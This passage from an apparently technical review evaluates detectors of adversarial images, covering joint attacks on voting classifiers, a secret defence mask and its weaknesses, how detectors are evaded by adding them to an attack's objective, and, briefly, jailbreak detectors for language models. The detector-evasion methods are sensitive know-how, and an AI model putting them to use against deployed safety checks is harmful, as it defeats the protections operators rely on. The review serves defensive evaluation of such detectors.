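| Defence perturbation with Gaussian noise | 97.8% / 8.8% | 95.4% / 11.9% | 94.4% / 8.0% |

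The first four methods flagged robust examples less often than clean images. Given 1,000 of each, VisionGuard would flag about 43 robust examples and 149 clean images, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. Flagging 14.9 percent of all inputs at random would catch more than three times as many robust examples.

This happens because the attack optimises its examples for stability, which no one does for a photograph. Suppose the transformation changes a robust example's output from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.998, 0.002), and a slightly ambiguous photograph's output from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5). The robust example's KL score is about 0.0004, roughly a fiftieth of the photograph's score of about 0.020. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to flag the robust example would also flag the photograph. A detector could also treat unusual stability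 as suspicious, but none of the five methods does.

Randomisation and basic pixel deflection resemble the transformations in the attack, so their failure is unsurprising. JPEG compression and wavelet filtering are different operations, and the attack could not have computed gradients through them. Nesti and colleagues say that the failure of these two is unexplained, and suggest that robustness may transfer between transformations much as adversarial examples transfer between networks. A plausible explanation is that blurring, compression and wavelet filtering all remove fine detail, so a perturbation that has to survive blurring must rely on coarser patterns, which the other two also leave in place.

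The exact rates are harder to interpret because Nesti and colleagues chose the thresholds for VisionGuard and their own detector that gave the "best rate", without defining "best". A threshold so high that VisionGuard never flagged anything would have produced 0 percent for both rates, which is arguably better than 4.3 and 14.9 percent. Nesti and colleagues also do not say whether they kept the same threshold across the three sets, as they would have to in practice. The 94.4 percent may therefore be somewhat optimistic, but the choice of threshold is unlikely to explain the gap between 94.4 and 4.3 percent.

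### The defence perturbation

The defence perturbation, d, is a fixed mask of pixel values that the defender adds to every incoming image. It is meant to make transformation-robust examples sensitive to transformations again. Nesti and colleagues took the idea from universal adversarial perturbations, in which an attacker computes a single mask that fools a network on many images.

To compute the mask, the defender first makes a set of robust examples and adds their clean originals. Let x′ be any image in this set, c its correct label and a the label that the network should give it, which is the attacker's target for an adversarial example and c for a clean image. For each image in turn, the defender takes gradient steps on d to reduce

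L(f(x′ + d), a) + Σⱼ L(f(Tⱼ(x′ + d)), c) + k · ‖d‖₂², with j from 1 to N

Suppose x′ is a stop sign that the network labels "speed limit", even after blurring. The first term keeps the label of the masked image at "speed limit", while the second pushes the label of the blurred masked image to "stop sign". When both terms are small, the two outputs differ widely and the detector flags the image. For a clean stop sign, a and c are both "stop sign", so the two terms push towards the same label and the outputs stay close. For the voting system, Nesti and colleagues sum these loss terms over all three networks, so the mask is itself a joint perturbation.

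Nesti and colleagues describe the mask as an "opposite average robust perturbation". It has to work on images that were not used to compute it, so robust perturbations made for different images must have a good deal in common. The 2,700 test examples came from such images, and the result therefore supports that assumption for examples made by the same procedure. The assumption might not hold for examples made in another way. All of the robust sets used cross-entropy loss, and in the revised text they write that other losses "would certainly lead to different results", though they expect that a defender could compute a mask for those as well.

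Unfortunately, adding the mask also makes standard adversarial examples robust to the transformations. The objective doesn't prevent this because the set used to compute the mask contains robust and clean images but no standard adversarial examples. The final detector therefore treats the mask as another transformation. It runs the network on the image, the masked image and a transformed copy of the masked image, then computes one distance for the effect of the mask and another for the effect of the transformation. The score is the larger of the two. Standard examples are sensitive to almost any change, so the detector usually detects them when it adds the mask, while the network's output for robust examples changes when the detector transforms the masked image.

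The workaround reduces accuracy somewhat. On both standard sets in the Inception-v4 comparison, VisionGuard and randomisation caught more adversarial examples than the mask detector and raised fewer false alarms. The plots for the voting system also suggest a loss of accuracy. The table gives the lowest value labelled on each AUC axis, so its entries are approximate lower limits for all ten transformations, not measured results.

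| Joint examples | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-BFGS | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Standard, Carlini-Wagner | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Robust test set | 0 | 0.88 |
| Mask-robust set | – | 0.86 |

On the robust test set, the mask improved detection with all ten transformations, although Nesti and colleagues had computed it using only three. Rotation still worked poorly on every set. Shifting, scaling, shearing, mirroring and noise consistently worked well.

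Nesti and colleagues warn that this ranking may not carry over to other networks, because it probably depends on the architecture, the training images and how developers deformed those images during training. However, the same transformations ranked best and worst on all three networks in the study. Liu and colleagues tested standard adversarial examples from FGSM, its iterative version and the Carlini-Wagner attack on Inception-v3, and found that no single transformation reliably detected all three attacks. A defender therefore needs to test a transformation against each kind of attack they expect.

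### What voting added

To measure the effect of voting, Nesti and colleagues compared the three-network system with each network's own detector, using the mask in both cases. For each transformation, they report the smallest change in AUC across all settings, which is the worst case for voting. The table gives these changes, in hundredths of AUC, for three of the ten transformations.

| Transformation and set | VGG-19 | ResNet-v2-152 | Inception-v4 |
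|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, Carlini-Wagner | +4.90 | +2.74 | +0.50 |
| Shift, robust test set | +2.36 | +2.13 | +0.47 |
| Noise, Carlini-Wagner | +5.68 | +2.37 | +1.74 |
| Noise, robust test set | +4.79 | +3.48 | −0.47 |
| Rotation, Carlini-Wagner | +4.94 | −2.15 | −6.28 |
| Rotation, robust test set | +3.41 | +2.23 | −2.92 |

Voting improved 107 of the 120 worst-case figures across the ten transformations and four test sets. Twelve of the 13 losses were relative to Inception-v4, and the other was relative to ResNet-v2-152. Excluding rotation, no loss exceeded 0.005 AUC.

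The gains are largest relative to VGG-19 and smallest relative to Inception-v4, which suggests that Inception-v4 usually had the best detector of the three. Voting mostly helps an operator who has picked a weak network, and does much less for one who already runs the best network, at least at the least favourable settings. Similarly, Athalye and colleagues, citing He and colleagues, write that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

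Nesti and colleagues attribute the losses for rotation to differences in performance between the networks. Two weak detectors can outvote a strong one. If three independent detectors caught 95, 70 and 70 percent of the adversarial images, the majority would catch about 89 percent, less than the strong detector alone. An operator can avoid this by measuring each detector separately before combining them, and by choosing a transformation that works well on all the networks.

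### The case for keeping the mask secret

Adding a fixed mask is differentiable, and Nesti and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew the mask could make examples robust to it. But they argue that the attacker will not know it. Different sets of images lead to different masks, so the attacker would also need the exact data distribution behind the defender's mask, which they say can "easily be kept secret".

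They tested this by simulating an attacker who knows the method but not the mask. This attacker made 1,000 robust examples from other images, used them to compute a substitute mask, and then made 1,000 new examples that survived shifting, blurring, noise and the substitute mask. The defender could still detect these new examples with the real mask, with AUC values above roughly 0.86 for all ten transformations. Judging by the plots, imitating the mask helped the attacker little.

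The two sets of images came from the same collection, and Nesti and colleagues describe them as presumably similar. Even an attacker with similar data failed, which is a somewhat better result for the defender than their argument requires. But the defence then depends on keeping one particular mask, or the particular examples behind it, secret, and the experiment doesn't establish how close a substitute would have to be for an attack to succeed.

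The attacker also tried only one substitute mask. Each mask d turns a network f into a slightly different classifier, f(x + d), so an attacker could compute several masks and optimise against all of them at once, just as joint attacks use several known networks to fool an unknown one. If masks have enough in common, the examples would transfer better to the real mask. At 250 seconds per example, the 1,000 robust examples for each additional mask would take almost three days on the workstation that Nesti and colleagues used, but an attacker with more computers could produce them faster.

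An attacker who obtained the real mask would have a much easier task. For each network, the objective would need one loss on the image, one on the masked image and one on each of the three transformed masked copies. That makes 15 loss terms across the three networks, compared with 12 for the existing robust examples. Nesti and colleagues did not run this attack, so they report no detection rate for it.

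The usual objection to such secrecy is Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* cites it against defences that an attacker can get round by changing the attack, and aims for defences that still work when the attacker has information about them. Experience with detectors supports the objection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods and evaded all of them by adding the detector to the attack's loss function.

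The mask is somewhat like the secret key that the principle allows, since the method is public and a defender can replace a mask that leaks. However, a cryptographic key is one of an enormous number of possibilities, is easy to change, and is no easier to find for an attacker who knows a similar key. A new mask takes days to compute, and no one has measured how much a similar mask helps an attacker. Until someone does, the 94.4 percent on the robust test set is best read as the detection rate against attackers who do not take the mask into account.

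### Whether joint examples are harder to detect

In both versions of the text, Nesti and colleagues write that joint examples "proved to be more difficult to detect" than single-network ones. Both versions also state that every dataset in the study consists of joint examples, so there is no detection rate for single-network examples to compare. The paper classifies adversarial examples into four kinds, since each can be standard or robust and can target one network or several, and the experiments cover only the two joint kinds.

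None of the comparisons in the study varies the number of networks under attack. Standard and robust examples differ in whether the attack includes transformations, and L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner examples differ in the loss. The voting results compare one detector with three, but both use joint examples. Even the tests on Inception-v4 alone used examples optimised against all three networks. The authors may have noticed a difference in preliminary work, but neither version reports one.

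Their reason for the claim is that joint examples are adversarial for each of the selected networks. That explains why joint examples are more dangerous to a system that votes on labels, but not why a detector should miss them. In a vote on flags, it could make them easier to detect. As in the earlier stop-sign case, a standard example that fools only one network will probably draw one flag and pass the vote, while a joint one gives all three detectors something to flag. The standard example, though mostly harmless, could therefore be harder to detect, as measured by the share of images that the system flags.

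The claim makes more sense for one network's detector at a time. In the plots, the voting system's AUC on joint L-BFGS examples was at least about 0.93 with every transformation, and adding voting to the mask detectors changed the AUC by only a few hundredths in most cases. Each network's own detector therefore probably did nearly as well, so single-model L-BFGS examples could be only slightly easier to detect. The lower limit for Carlini-Wagner examples is about 0.70, so a larger difference is possible.

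For transformation-robust examples, the effect could be in either direction. Evading only Inception-v4's detector requires four loss terms, which should be easier to satisfy within the same strength limit than the joint attack's 12. But the joint attack might favour coarser patterns that survive more kinds of transformation. Separating these effects would require a comparison on matched images, targets and perturbation sizes.

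The study does establish that transformation-robust joint examples are far harder to detect than standard joint ones. On the same network, VisionGuard caught 99.7 percent of the standard L-BFGS examples and 4.3 percent of the robust ones. Both attacks targeted the same three networks and used the same loss. The robust attack ran for twice as many steps and used a different selection of images, but neither difference is likely to explain a drop of 95 points. Nearly all of it must come from adding the transformations to the objective.

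## What tests of other detectors show

Nesti and colleagues tested joint examples only on detectors that transform the input. Studies of other detectors give more evidence about what makes an adversarial image detectable, but few of them tested attacks on several image classifiers at once.

### Detectors trained to recognise adversarial images

A learned detector is a second classifier, trained to separate clean inputs from adversarial ones. It can catch nearly all examples from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two such detectors on MNIST. Grosse and colleagues had retrained the image classifier with an extra label for adversarial inputs, while Gong and colleagues had trained a separate two-label network. The two detectors caught 98.5 and 98 percent of examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had also produced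 the adversarial examples used to train them. On CIFAR-10, detecting 70 percent of adversarial examples meant also flagging 40 percent of clean images.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked with knowledge of each detector. Against Grosse's, they ran their usual attack on the retrained network and succeeded every time, with a mean L2 size of 2.26 instead of 2.05. Gong's detector is a separate network, so they merged it with the classifier. If Z is the classifier's largest logit and D is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector would flag the image, they added one more label with the logit

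(D + 1) · Z

Suppose Z is 8. If D is 0.5, the extra label has a logit of 12, so the merged network outputs that label. If D is −0.5, the extra label's logit is only 4, and the network outputs the ordinary label. An attack that makes the merged network output an ordinary target label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. This attack also succeeded every time, with a mean perturbation size of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the detectors increased the required perturbation by less than 5 percent. The exact formula matters because Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

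The ten detectors came from seven papers. Three use a second network, three use principal component analysis, two use other statistical tests, and two blur the input or randomise the network's computation. Against attacks designed to evade them, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six of the ten also did significantly worse than their designers had believed against an attack that was not designed to evade detectors.

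He et al. tested whether weak detectors become strong when combined, using Gong's detector and two others on CIFAR-10. Metzen et al. train a detector on the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman et al. estimate how typical an image's final hidden layer is of clean images. The combined system flags an image if any of the three detectors does. To attack it, He et al. used the same merged network, with D set to the largest of the three detector logits. Each step of the attack therefore targets the detector with the largest logit, much as a min-max attack puts more weight on the network that is hardest to fool.

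The mean L2 size rose from 0.11 for the undefended classifier to 0.18 with all three detectors, which He and colleagues report as a 60 percent increase. This is a much larger percentage increase than Gong's detector alone had caused. The root-mean-square change rose only from about 0.5 to 0.8 brightness steps out of 255, which is still too small to see.

They also made examples against each detector separately and tested them on the other two. The table gives the share that fooled each detector.

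| Detector tested | Made against Gong's | Made against Metzen's | Made against Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | 100% | 51% | 21% |
| Metzen's | 43% | 100% | 18% |
| Feinman's | 96% | 92% | 100% |

He and colleagues suggest that this transfer explains why the combination was weak, but it explains only part of the result. Feinman's detector adds almost nothing against an example that already evades one of the others, though Gong's and Metzen's detectors each catch about half of the examples made against the other. A single faint perturbation still evaded all three. Modest transfer between detectors is therefore poor evidence that they will withstand a joint attack.

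The perturbation in this experiment had to fool only one image classifier, along with three detectors. The result shows how little it takes to evade several detectors at once, but not whether fooling more image classifiers makes an example easier or harder to flag.

### Detectors that rely on disagreement

In *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017) built a detector from five image classifiers, trained together to label clean images correctly but disagree on randomly perturbed copies. The training loss is the average cross-entropy on clean images plus a penalty for agreement on the copies. The penalty is the average dot product of the softmax outputs of each pair of networks. With two labels, the dot product is 0.82 if both networks output (0.9, 0.1), but 0.18 if one outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other outputs (0.1, 0.9).

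Each of the system's five networks ranks the possible labels for an image, starting from 0 for the most likely. The system adds up each label's five ranks and uses the lowest total as its measure of disagreement. It flags the image if that total exceeds 2 on MNIST or 5 on CIFAR-10.

An example that fools only one of the five networks does not properly test this system. The other four still rank the correct label first, so the total for that label is probably 1 or 2, and the system accepts the image and labels it correctly. An untargeted attack on all five may push them towards different wrong labels, and the system detects such disagreement. A targeted joint example avoids both problems. If all five networks rank the same false label first, the total is 0 and no threshold can flag the image.

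Bagnall and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results can be used to calculate how often the system accepted an image and labelled it wrongly, which is what an attacker wants. The table includes clean images because the networks mislabel some of those too.

| Input | Flagged | Accepted with a wrong label | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 4.6% | 15% | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack on the summed logits | 68.1% | 30% | 2.3 |
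| Iterative attack on cross-entropy | 48.8% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Iterative attack, agreement term weighted 0.27 | 27.1% | 49% | 1.0 |
| Iterative attack, agreement term weighted 1 | 7.9% | 37% | 1.0 |

The first attack has the weakness of averaged logits described earlier, because a few confident networks can dominate the sum while others still score another label higher. Bagnall and colleagues expected that maximising the summed logits would also produce high agreement, but the detection rate of 68.1 percent suggests that the networks often disagreed. Adding an agreement term to the iterative attack reduced the detection rate without producing more undetected errors. Agreement on the correct label also satisfies that term, and at a weight of 1 the ensemble still classified 57 percent of the images correctly.

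A sum of five targeted losses has no such conflict, because agreement on the false label reduces every term, but none of the attacks used that objective. Another result suggests that the informed attacks were far from the best possible. When a Carlini-Wagner attack that ignored the defence was run at a very high confidence setting, the detector flagged only 7.0 percent of images and accuracy fell to 9.6 percent, so at least 83 percent of the images were misclassified without being flagged. The perturbations had a mean L2 size of 3.3, which Bagnall and colleagues consider very high, so part of the attack's advantage came from their size.

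The detector also often flags harmless images as adversarial. It flagged 39.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images that contained harmless random noise of up to about 5 brightness steps, and 30.4 percent of noisy MNIST images.

### Flagging inputs that are too stable

A detector can try to catch transformation-robust examples by treating extreme stability as suspicious too. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed such a detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. It adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the network's output changes a lot. It also counts the gradient steps an attack needs to change the image's label, and flags the image if it takes too many. A clean photograph usually takes only a few because it lies close to some decision boundary.

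Pushing an example deep into the wrong class helps it pass the noise check but makes the other check harder to pass, because changing its label then takes a longer attack. However, clean photographs pass both checks, so an image can be both steady under noise and close to a boundary. The attacker has to find such an image close to the original. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks tailored to thirteen published defences, including this one, and circumvented them all.

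A two-sided check also flags more clean images than either limit would alone. If 5 percent of clean images fall beyond each limit and none fall beyond both, the false-positive rate is 10 percent.

Joint examples might be unusually easy for such a check to catch. A perturbation large enough to fool the most resistant network can carry the image far past the boundaries of the others, and the detectors on those networks could then flag it as too stable. The attacker could respond by penalising any excess lead of the top label over the second-best, which would add one constraint per network. This prediction comes from the linear model and would be easy to test by recording that lead for each network.

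### Combining nine transformations

Liu and colleagues instead combined nine transformation scores in a learned detector called AdvJudge. It computes the KL divergence between Inception-v3's output on an image and its output on each of nine transformed copies. A small network then uses these nine scores to classify the image as adversarial or not.

They had good reason to combine the scores, because the best transformation depends on the attack. The table gives detection rates from their tests of single transformations. FGSM and the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step many times, could each change a pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps.

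| Transformation | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 100% | 78% | 32% | 9% |
| Horizontal flip | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Enlarge by 10 percent | 100% | 73% | 13% | 13% |
| Rotate by 30° | 93% | 83% | 79% | 27% |
| Replace each pixel by the local minimum | 91% | 70% | 90% | 17% |

All of these adversarial images are standard single-model examples. Enlargement caught every Carlini-Wagner example, but it flagged the iterative ones at a rate barely above its false-alarm rate. The choice of attack alone can therefore change the detection rate by more than 80 percentage points. A comparison between joint and single-model examples means little unless the tester uses the same attack for both.

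AdvJudge reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single transformation. It caught 94 percent of adversarial test images, and 92 percent of the images it flagged were adversarial, which implies that it flagged about 8 percent of clean images. These results are good, but the test was narrow. Liu and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same three attacks, computed every adversarial example against Inception-v3 alone, and report no attack designed to evade AdvJudge.

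Their analysis of errors suggests where such an attack might begin. AdvJudge missed one Carlini-Wagner example although all nine of its scores appear to exceed Liu and colleagues' thresholds for the single detectors. The score for added noise was 2.94, about ten times its threshold, but it pushed AdvJudge strongly towards a clean verdict. On average, too, sensitivity to noise pushed AdvJudge towards that verdict. An attacker with access to its gradients might therefore evade it by making an example less stable under noise, which would be easier than making the example survive all nine transformations.

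### What a perfect detector would imply

The repeated failure of detectors has a partial theoretical explanation. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier. Suppose a system either labels an input or rejects it. Call it robust at distance ε on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, gives either the correct label or a rejection. A new classifier can then label any input z as follows:

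1. Search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system does not reject.
2. Output the label that the system gives to that image.

If z is an adversarial version of x with a perturbation no larger than ε/2, the search must succeed, because x is within range and the system accepts it. Any other accepted image the search could find is within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x. Its label must be correct because the system is robust at that distance. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every clean image where the original system was robust at ε.

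Thus, if a system withstands every perturbation of up to 8 brightness steps on 90 percent of images, there must also be a classifier that withstands every perturbation of up to 4 steps on the same 90 percent without rejecting any inputs. If no one has come close to building such a classifier, there is reason to doubt the claim about the detector.

The suspicion is not a refutation. The search in the first step covers so many images that the new classifier may be far too slow to run. It could therefore exist in principle even if every practical classifier remains fragile. The reduction also concerns protection against all perturbations within a limit, which a high detection rate on one fixed set of adversarial images does not imply. The argument treats all the networks and detectors in a voting system as a single function, so it applies however many networks the system has.

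### Joint attacks on detectors of AI-generated images

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used joint optimisation on a larger scale, against seven detectors of AI-generated images. Here "detector" means a two-label classifier that decides whether an image is real or generated, and it is the target of the attack. Nothing in the experiment checks for adversarial perturbations, so the results show how well joint examples fool classifiers and are only indirect evidence about detecting such examples.

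The attack averages the detectors' cross-entropy losses and takes ten gradient steps, with a limit on the change to each pixel. To test transfer, Eddoubi and colleagues left out one detector at a time, optimised the images against the other six, and tested them on the one left out. They also attacked each detector alone and tested those images on the rest. The table gives the drop in AUC as a percentage of the AUC on clean images, for a limit of 16 brightness steps. The last two columns apply to the joint examples. CLIP is a large network pretrained on images and captions.

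| Detector left out | Single detector, weakest to strongest | Joint | Joint, random flip | Joint, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-based ResNet (Cavia) | 27.8–59.4% | 54.7% | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| ResNet (Wang) | 3.6–99.3% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| Modified ResNet (Corvi) | 3.6–93.3% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 83.2% |
| ConvNeXt (Chen) | 5.9–90.8% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 73.9% |
| CLIP (Chen) | 0.6–95.3% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 55.3% |
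| CLIP (Koutlis) | 18.5–95.4% | 94.3% | 91.2% | 67.2% |
| CLIP (Ojha) | 3.4–91.6% | 86.5% | 78.6% | 45.2% |

Joint examples, which are optimised against several detectors at once, worked on every detector, whereas every attack on a single detector left at least one other almost unaffected. An attacker using joint examples therefore does not have to guess which detector resembles the target. But on six of the seven detectors, examples made on the best single source detector did better than joint ones. The Wang detector, for instance, lost 99.3 percent of its AUC to examples made on the closely related Corvi detector, and 73.5 percent to joint ones.

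Transfer was mostly weaker on detectors outside this group of seven. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised the released images against all seven and tested them on nine others. At the same limit, AUC fell by 12.6–27.7 percent for four detectors the team had built by training linear classifiers on top of pretrained networks, and by 20.0–81.1 percent for five recent detectors from other groups.

The attack wasn't designed to withstand transformations, but the examples mostly survived random flips. The test flipped each image with probability one half, so flipping every image might have had roughly twice the effect. JPEG compression at quality 75 hardly affected the attack on the four convolutional detectors, but removed much of its effect on the three based on CLIP. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again reduced the losses in AUC to between 3.2 and 60.9 percent. Eddoubi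 and colleagues measure these losses against the AUC on clean, unprocessed images, so part of the remaining loss may come from the shrinking itself.

In the ImageNet experiment, by contrast, mirroring detected standard joint examples well. Three features of the RAID experiment could explain the difference. Its perturbations are larger than most of those in detection studies, its task has only two labels, and its AUC, calculated over a whole set of images, does not show how far each output moved. A standard joint example can survive some transformations by accident, depending on the network and the transformation. Eddoubi and colleagues expect that optimising for transformations would make their examples transfer less well to unknown detectors. If so, an attacker without access to the target has to trade robustness to transformations against transfer.

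### Detectors from 2026

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test images in batches rather than one at a time. Their detector compares each batch with a set of clean reference images using two statistics. The first compares how widely the classifier's internal features spread across the images. The second compares how the features vary when the detector adds Gaussian noise to each image several times. They set the threshold by shuffling the two sets together many times and measuring the differences that arise by chance. This limits false alarms to a chosen rate, here 5 percent of clean batches.

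The spread statistic squares the difference between the suspect batch and the clean images, so it rises whether the suspect images are more or less varied than the clean ones. The noise statistic resembles an input-transformation detector, but it uses internal features and does not require a large change in any single image's label.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a detector-aware attack, which raises the classifier's loss while reducing the statistic the detector uses. The table shows the share of adversarial batches detected for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 4 steps out of 255.

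| Statistic | Ordinary attack, 10 images | Detector-aware, 10 images | Detector-aware, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The spread statistic was perfect against the ordinary attack but nearly useless on small batches against the informed one. The combined test held up much better, and this is the most encouraging detector-aware result discussed here. However, the test flags a whole batch without identifying which images are adversarial, and a harmless change in the incoming pictures can also trigger it. Detection also weakens when the attacker hides a few adversarial images among clean ones. When 10 of the 50 images in a batch came from the ordinary attack, the combined test detected 35 percent of batches.

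These experiments attack one classifier. A voting system using the method would have to compute the statistics on each network's features, and a joint attack would have to keep all of those statistics close to normal. A batch also gives the attacker less freedom than a single image, since the perturbations have to look ordinary as a group.

A detector that uses a classifier's internal features becomes useless when the classifier is replaced. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem by keeping the part of the detector that models relationships between layers and training a small interface to the new network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the method on three image datasets and three changes of network, using four attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together. Across all these tests, it had a higher overall AUC than a detector trained from scratch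 on the new network, although training from scratch remained competitive when data were very scarce.

Those attacks are detector-aware, but they target the new classifier and its detector, not a group of image classifiers. A joint attack on the old and new classifiers would be a natural extra test, because the adapted detector runs the old classifier on the same image and uses its features to correct the new classifier's features. A perturbation optimised against both could disrupt this correction as well as change the label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far block gradients through the old classifier's features during training. A tester who reused that code for an attack would need to restore those gradients, or the attack would be optimised without accounting for one of the detector's inputs.

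### Three readings of the evidence

The main argument that joint examples are harder to detect is that they transfer better to classifiers not used in the attack. RAID's results partly support this: joint examples fooled every kind of detector and mostly still worked after being flipped. But under the same pixel limit, an example made on one well-chosen network was usually more effective against the left-out network. Optimising against more networks therefore broadens the range of models an example fools, but it doesn't guarantee that the example, or a transformed copy of it, will fool any one of them more reliably.

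Joint examples could also be easier to detect, because they often need larger perturbations and give several detectors a chance to flag them. The effect of perturbation size depends on the detector. USAD, which tests for unusual features, detected larger perturbations more reliably, as expected. The effect can be the reverse for transformation detectors. Sharma and Chen evaded feature squeezing by increasing confidence, which also made their perturbations larger. Enlarging a joint perturbation could therefore make it easier for a feature-based detector to flag and harder for one that blurs the image. Bagnall and colleagues' ensemble easily flags a joint attack that leaves its networks disagreeing, but cannot detect one that makes them agree.

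The remaining possibility, that the number of classifiers hardly matters once the attack takes the detector into account, has the most support. Carlini and Wagner evaded several kinds of detectors on single classifiers, He and colleagues evaded three detectors at once with an imperceptible perturbation, and Nesti and colleagues' joint examples became hard to detect when the attack included the transformations. In each case, the decisive change was adding the detector to the attack's objective. The support is strongest when the attacker can enlarge the perturbation. Under a tight limit, each extra network or detector adds a constraint, and the joint attack may fail on images where a single-model attack would succeed. USAD's results show that attacks that take the detector into account do not always succeed either.

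On present evidence, an attack on one network that takes its detector into account is likely to test that detector harder than an attack that targets several networks but ignores the detector. Testing a system in which several networks vote requires an attack that targets them jointly and takes the detectors into account, because an example built to fool one network may never produce a wrong label for the detectors to catch.

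## Judging a reported detection rate

### Setting the threshold

A detection rate can be misleading, even against a strong attack, if the tester chooses the detection threshold after seeing the results. An operator has to choose a threshold without knowing which attack is coming, so the tester should do the same. The tester sets aside clean images that are in neither the training set nor the test set, scores them, and sets the threshold at the score that, say, 5 percent of them exceed. Xu and colleagues used only clean images to set their threshold.

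The detector in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) is a second network, the verifier, which flags an image when it gives low probability to the classifier's label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reserved 15 percent of their training images to set the threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5 percent. On the test images, the rate averaged 5.1 to 5.6 percent across three datasets. According to *PASA* (2024), a detector is very unlikely to have exactly the same false-positive rate on new images as on those used to set the threshold. The tester should therefore report the rate on the test images, not the target rate.

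Choosing the best threshold on the test images inflates a detector's measured performance, partly by chance. A detector is worthless if its scores follow the same distribution for clean and adversarial images. Yet with 100 images of each kind, the largest gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates at any threshold will average about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, the average gap is still about 3 points.

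The advantage can be larger if the tester picks a new threshold for each attack, which an operator cannot do. Nesti and colleagues probably did this for VisionGuard. Its false-positive rate ranged from 6.0 to 14.9 percent across the three test sets, while the rates for randomisation and pixel deflection, which have no such threshold, varied by less than 2 percentage points.

The clean images also have to resemble those the detector will receive in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. They set thresholds to flag 5 percent of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector then flagged 11.6 to 27.2 percent of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model. They had set each threshold with only 200 prompts, but estimated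 that chance could explain a rate of no more than about 9 percent. A threshold set on clear ImageNet photographs could likewise flag too many dark or blurred pictures from a vehicle's camera.

### AUC and detection at a fixed false-positive rate

The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results show how much information can be lost by reporting only the AUC. The table gives averages over three training runs, for attacks designed to account for the verifier.

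| Images and attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity limit | 0.79 | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit | 0.65 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers), L2 limit | 0.72 | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Flagging 5 percent of all images at random would catch 5 percent of the adversarial ones. The verifier therefore did worse than chance at that setting against the L2 attacks on these two datasets, although its AUC was well above 0.5.

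Tehabsim and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which a detector with an AUC of 0.918 on one kind of jailbreak caught 0.2 percent of those prompts at a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent. This can happen when adversarial inputs all have similar scores. For example, if every adversarial input scores higher than 92 percent of clean inputs and lower than the other 8 percent, the AUC is 0.92. A threshold that flags 5 percent of clean inputs then catches no attacks, but one that flags 9 percent catches them all. On another language model, the share of such jailbreaks caught rose from 11.4 to 100 percent as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent.

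Overall accuracy is even less informative. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20 percent of attacks with no false alarms has an accuracy of 60 percent. A detector that catches every attack but flags 80 percent of clean images has the same accuracy.

### When attacks are rare

Most test sets contain as many adversarial images as clean ones, but a system in use may rarely be attacked. If p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial is

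pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

With the defence perturbation, Nesti and colleagues' detector caught 94.4 percent of transformation-robust adversarial examples and flagged 8.0 percent of clean images. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector would flag about 94 of the 100 adversarial ones and 7,992 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 1.2 percent of the flagged inputs would be adversarial.

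The table gives this percentage for other attack frequencies and false-positive rates. It keeps the true-positive rate at 94.4 percent, which makes the results at lower false-positive rates look better than they should, because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks.

| Adversarial inputs | 8% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 92.2% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
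| 1 in 10 | 56.7% | 91.3% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10.6% | 48.8% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 8.6% | 48.6% |

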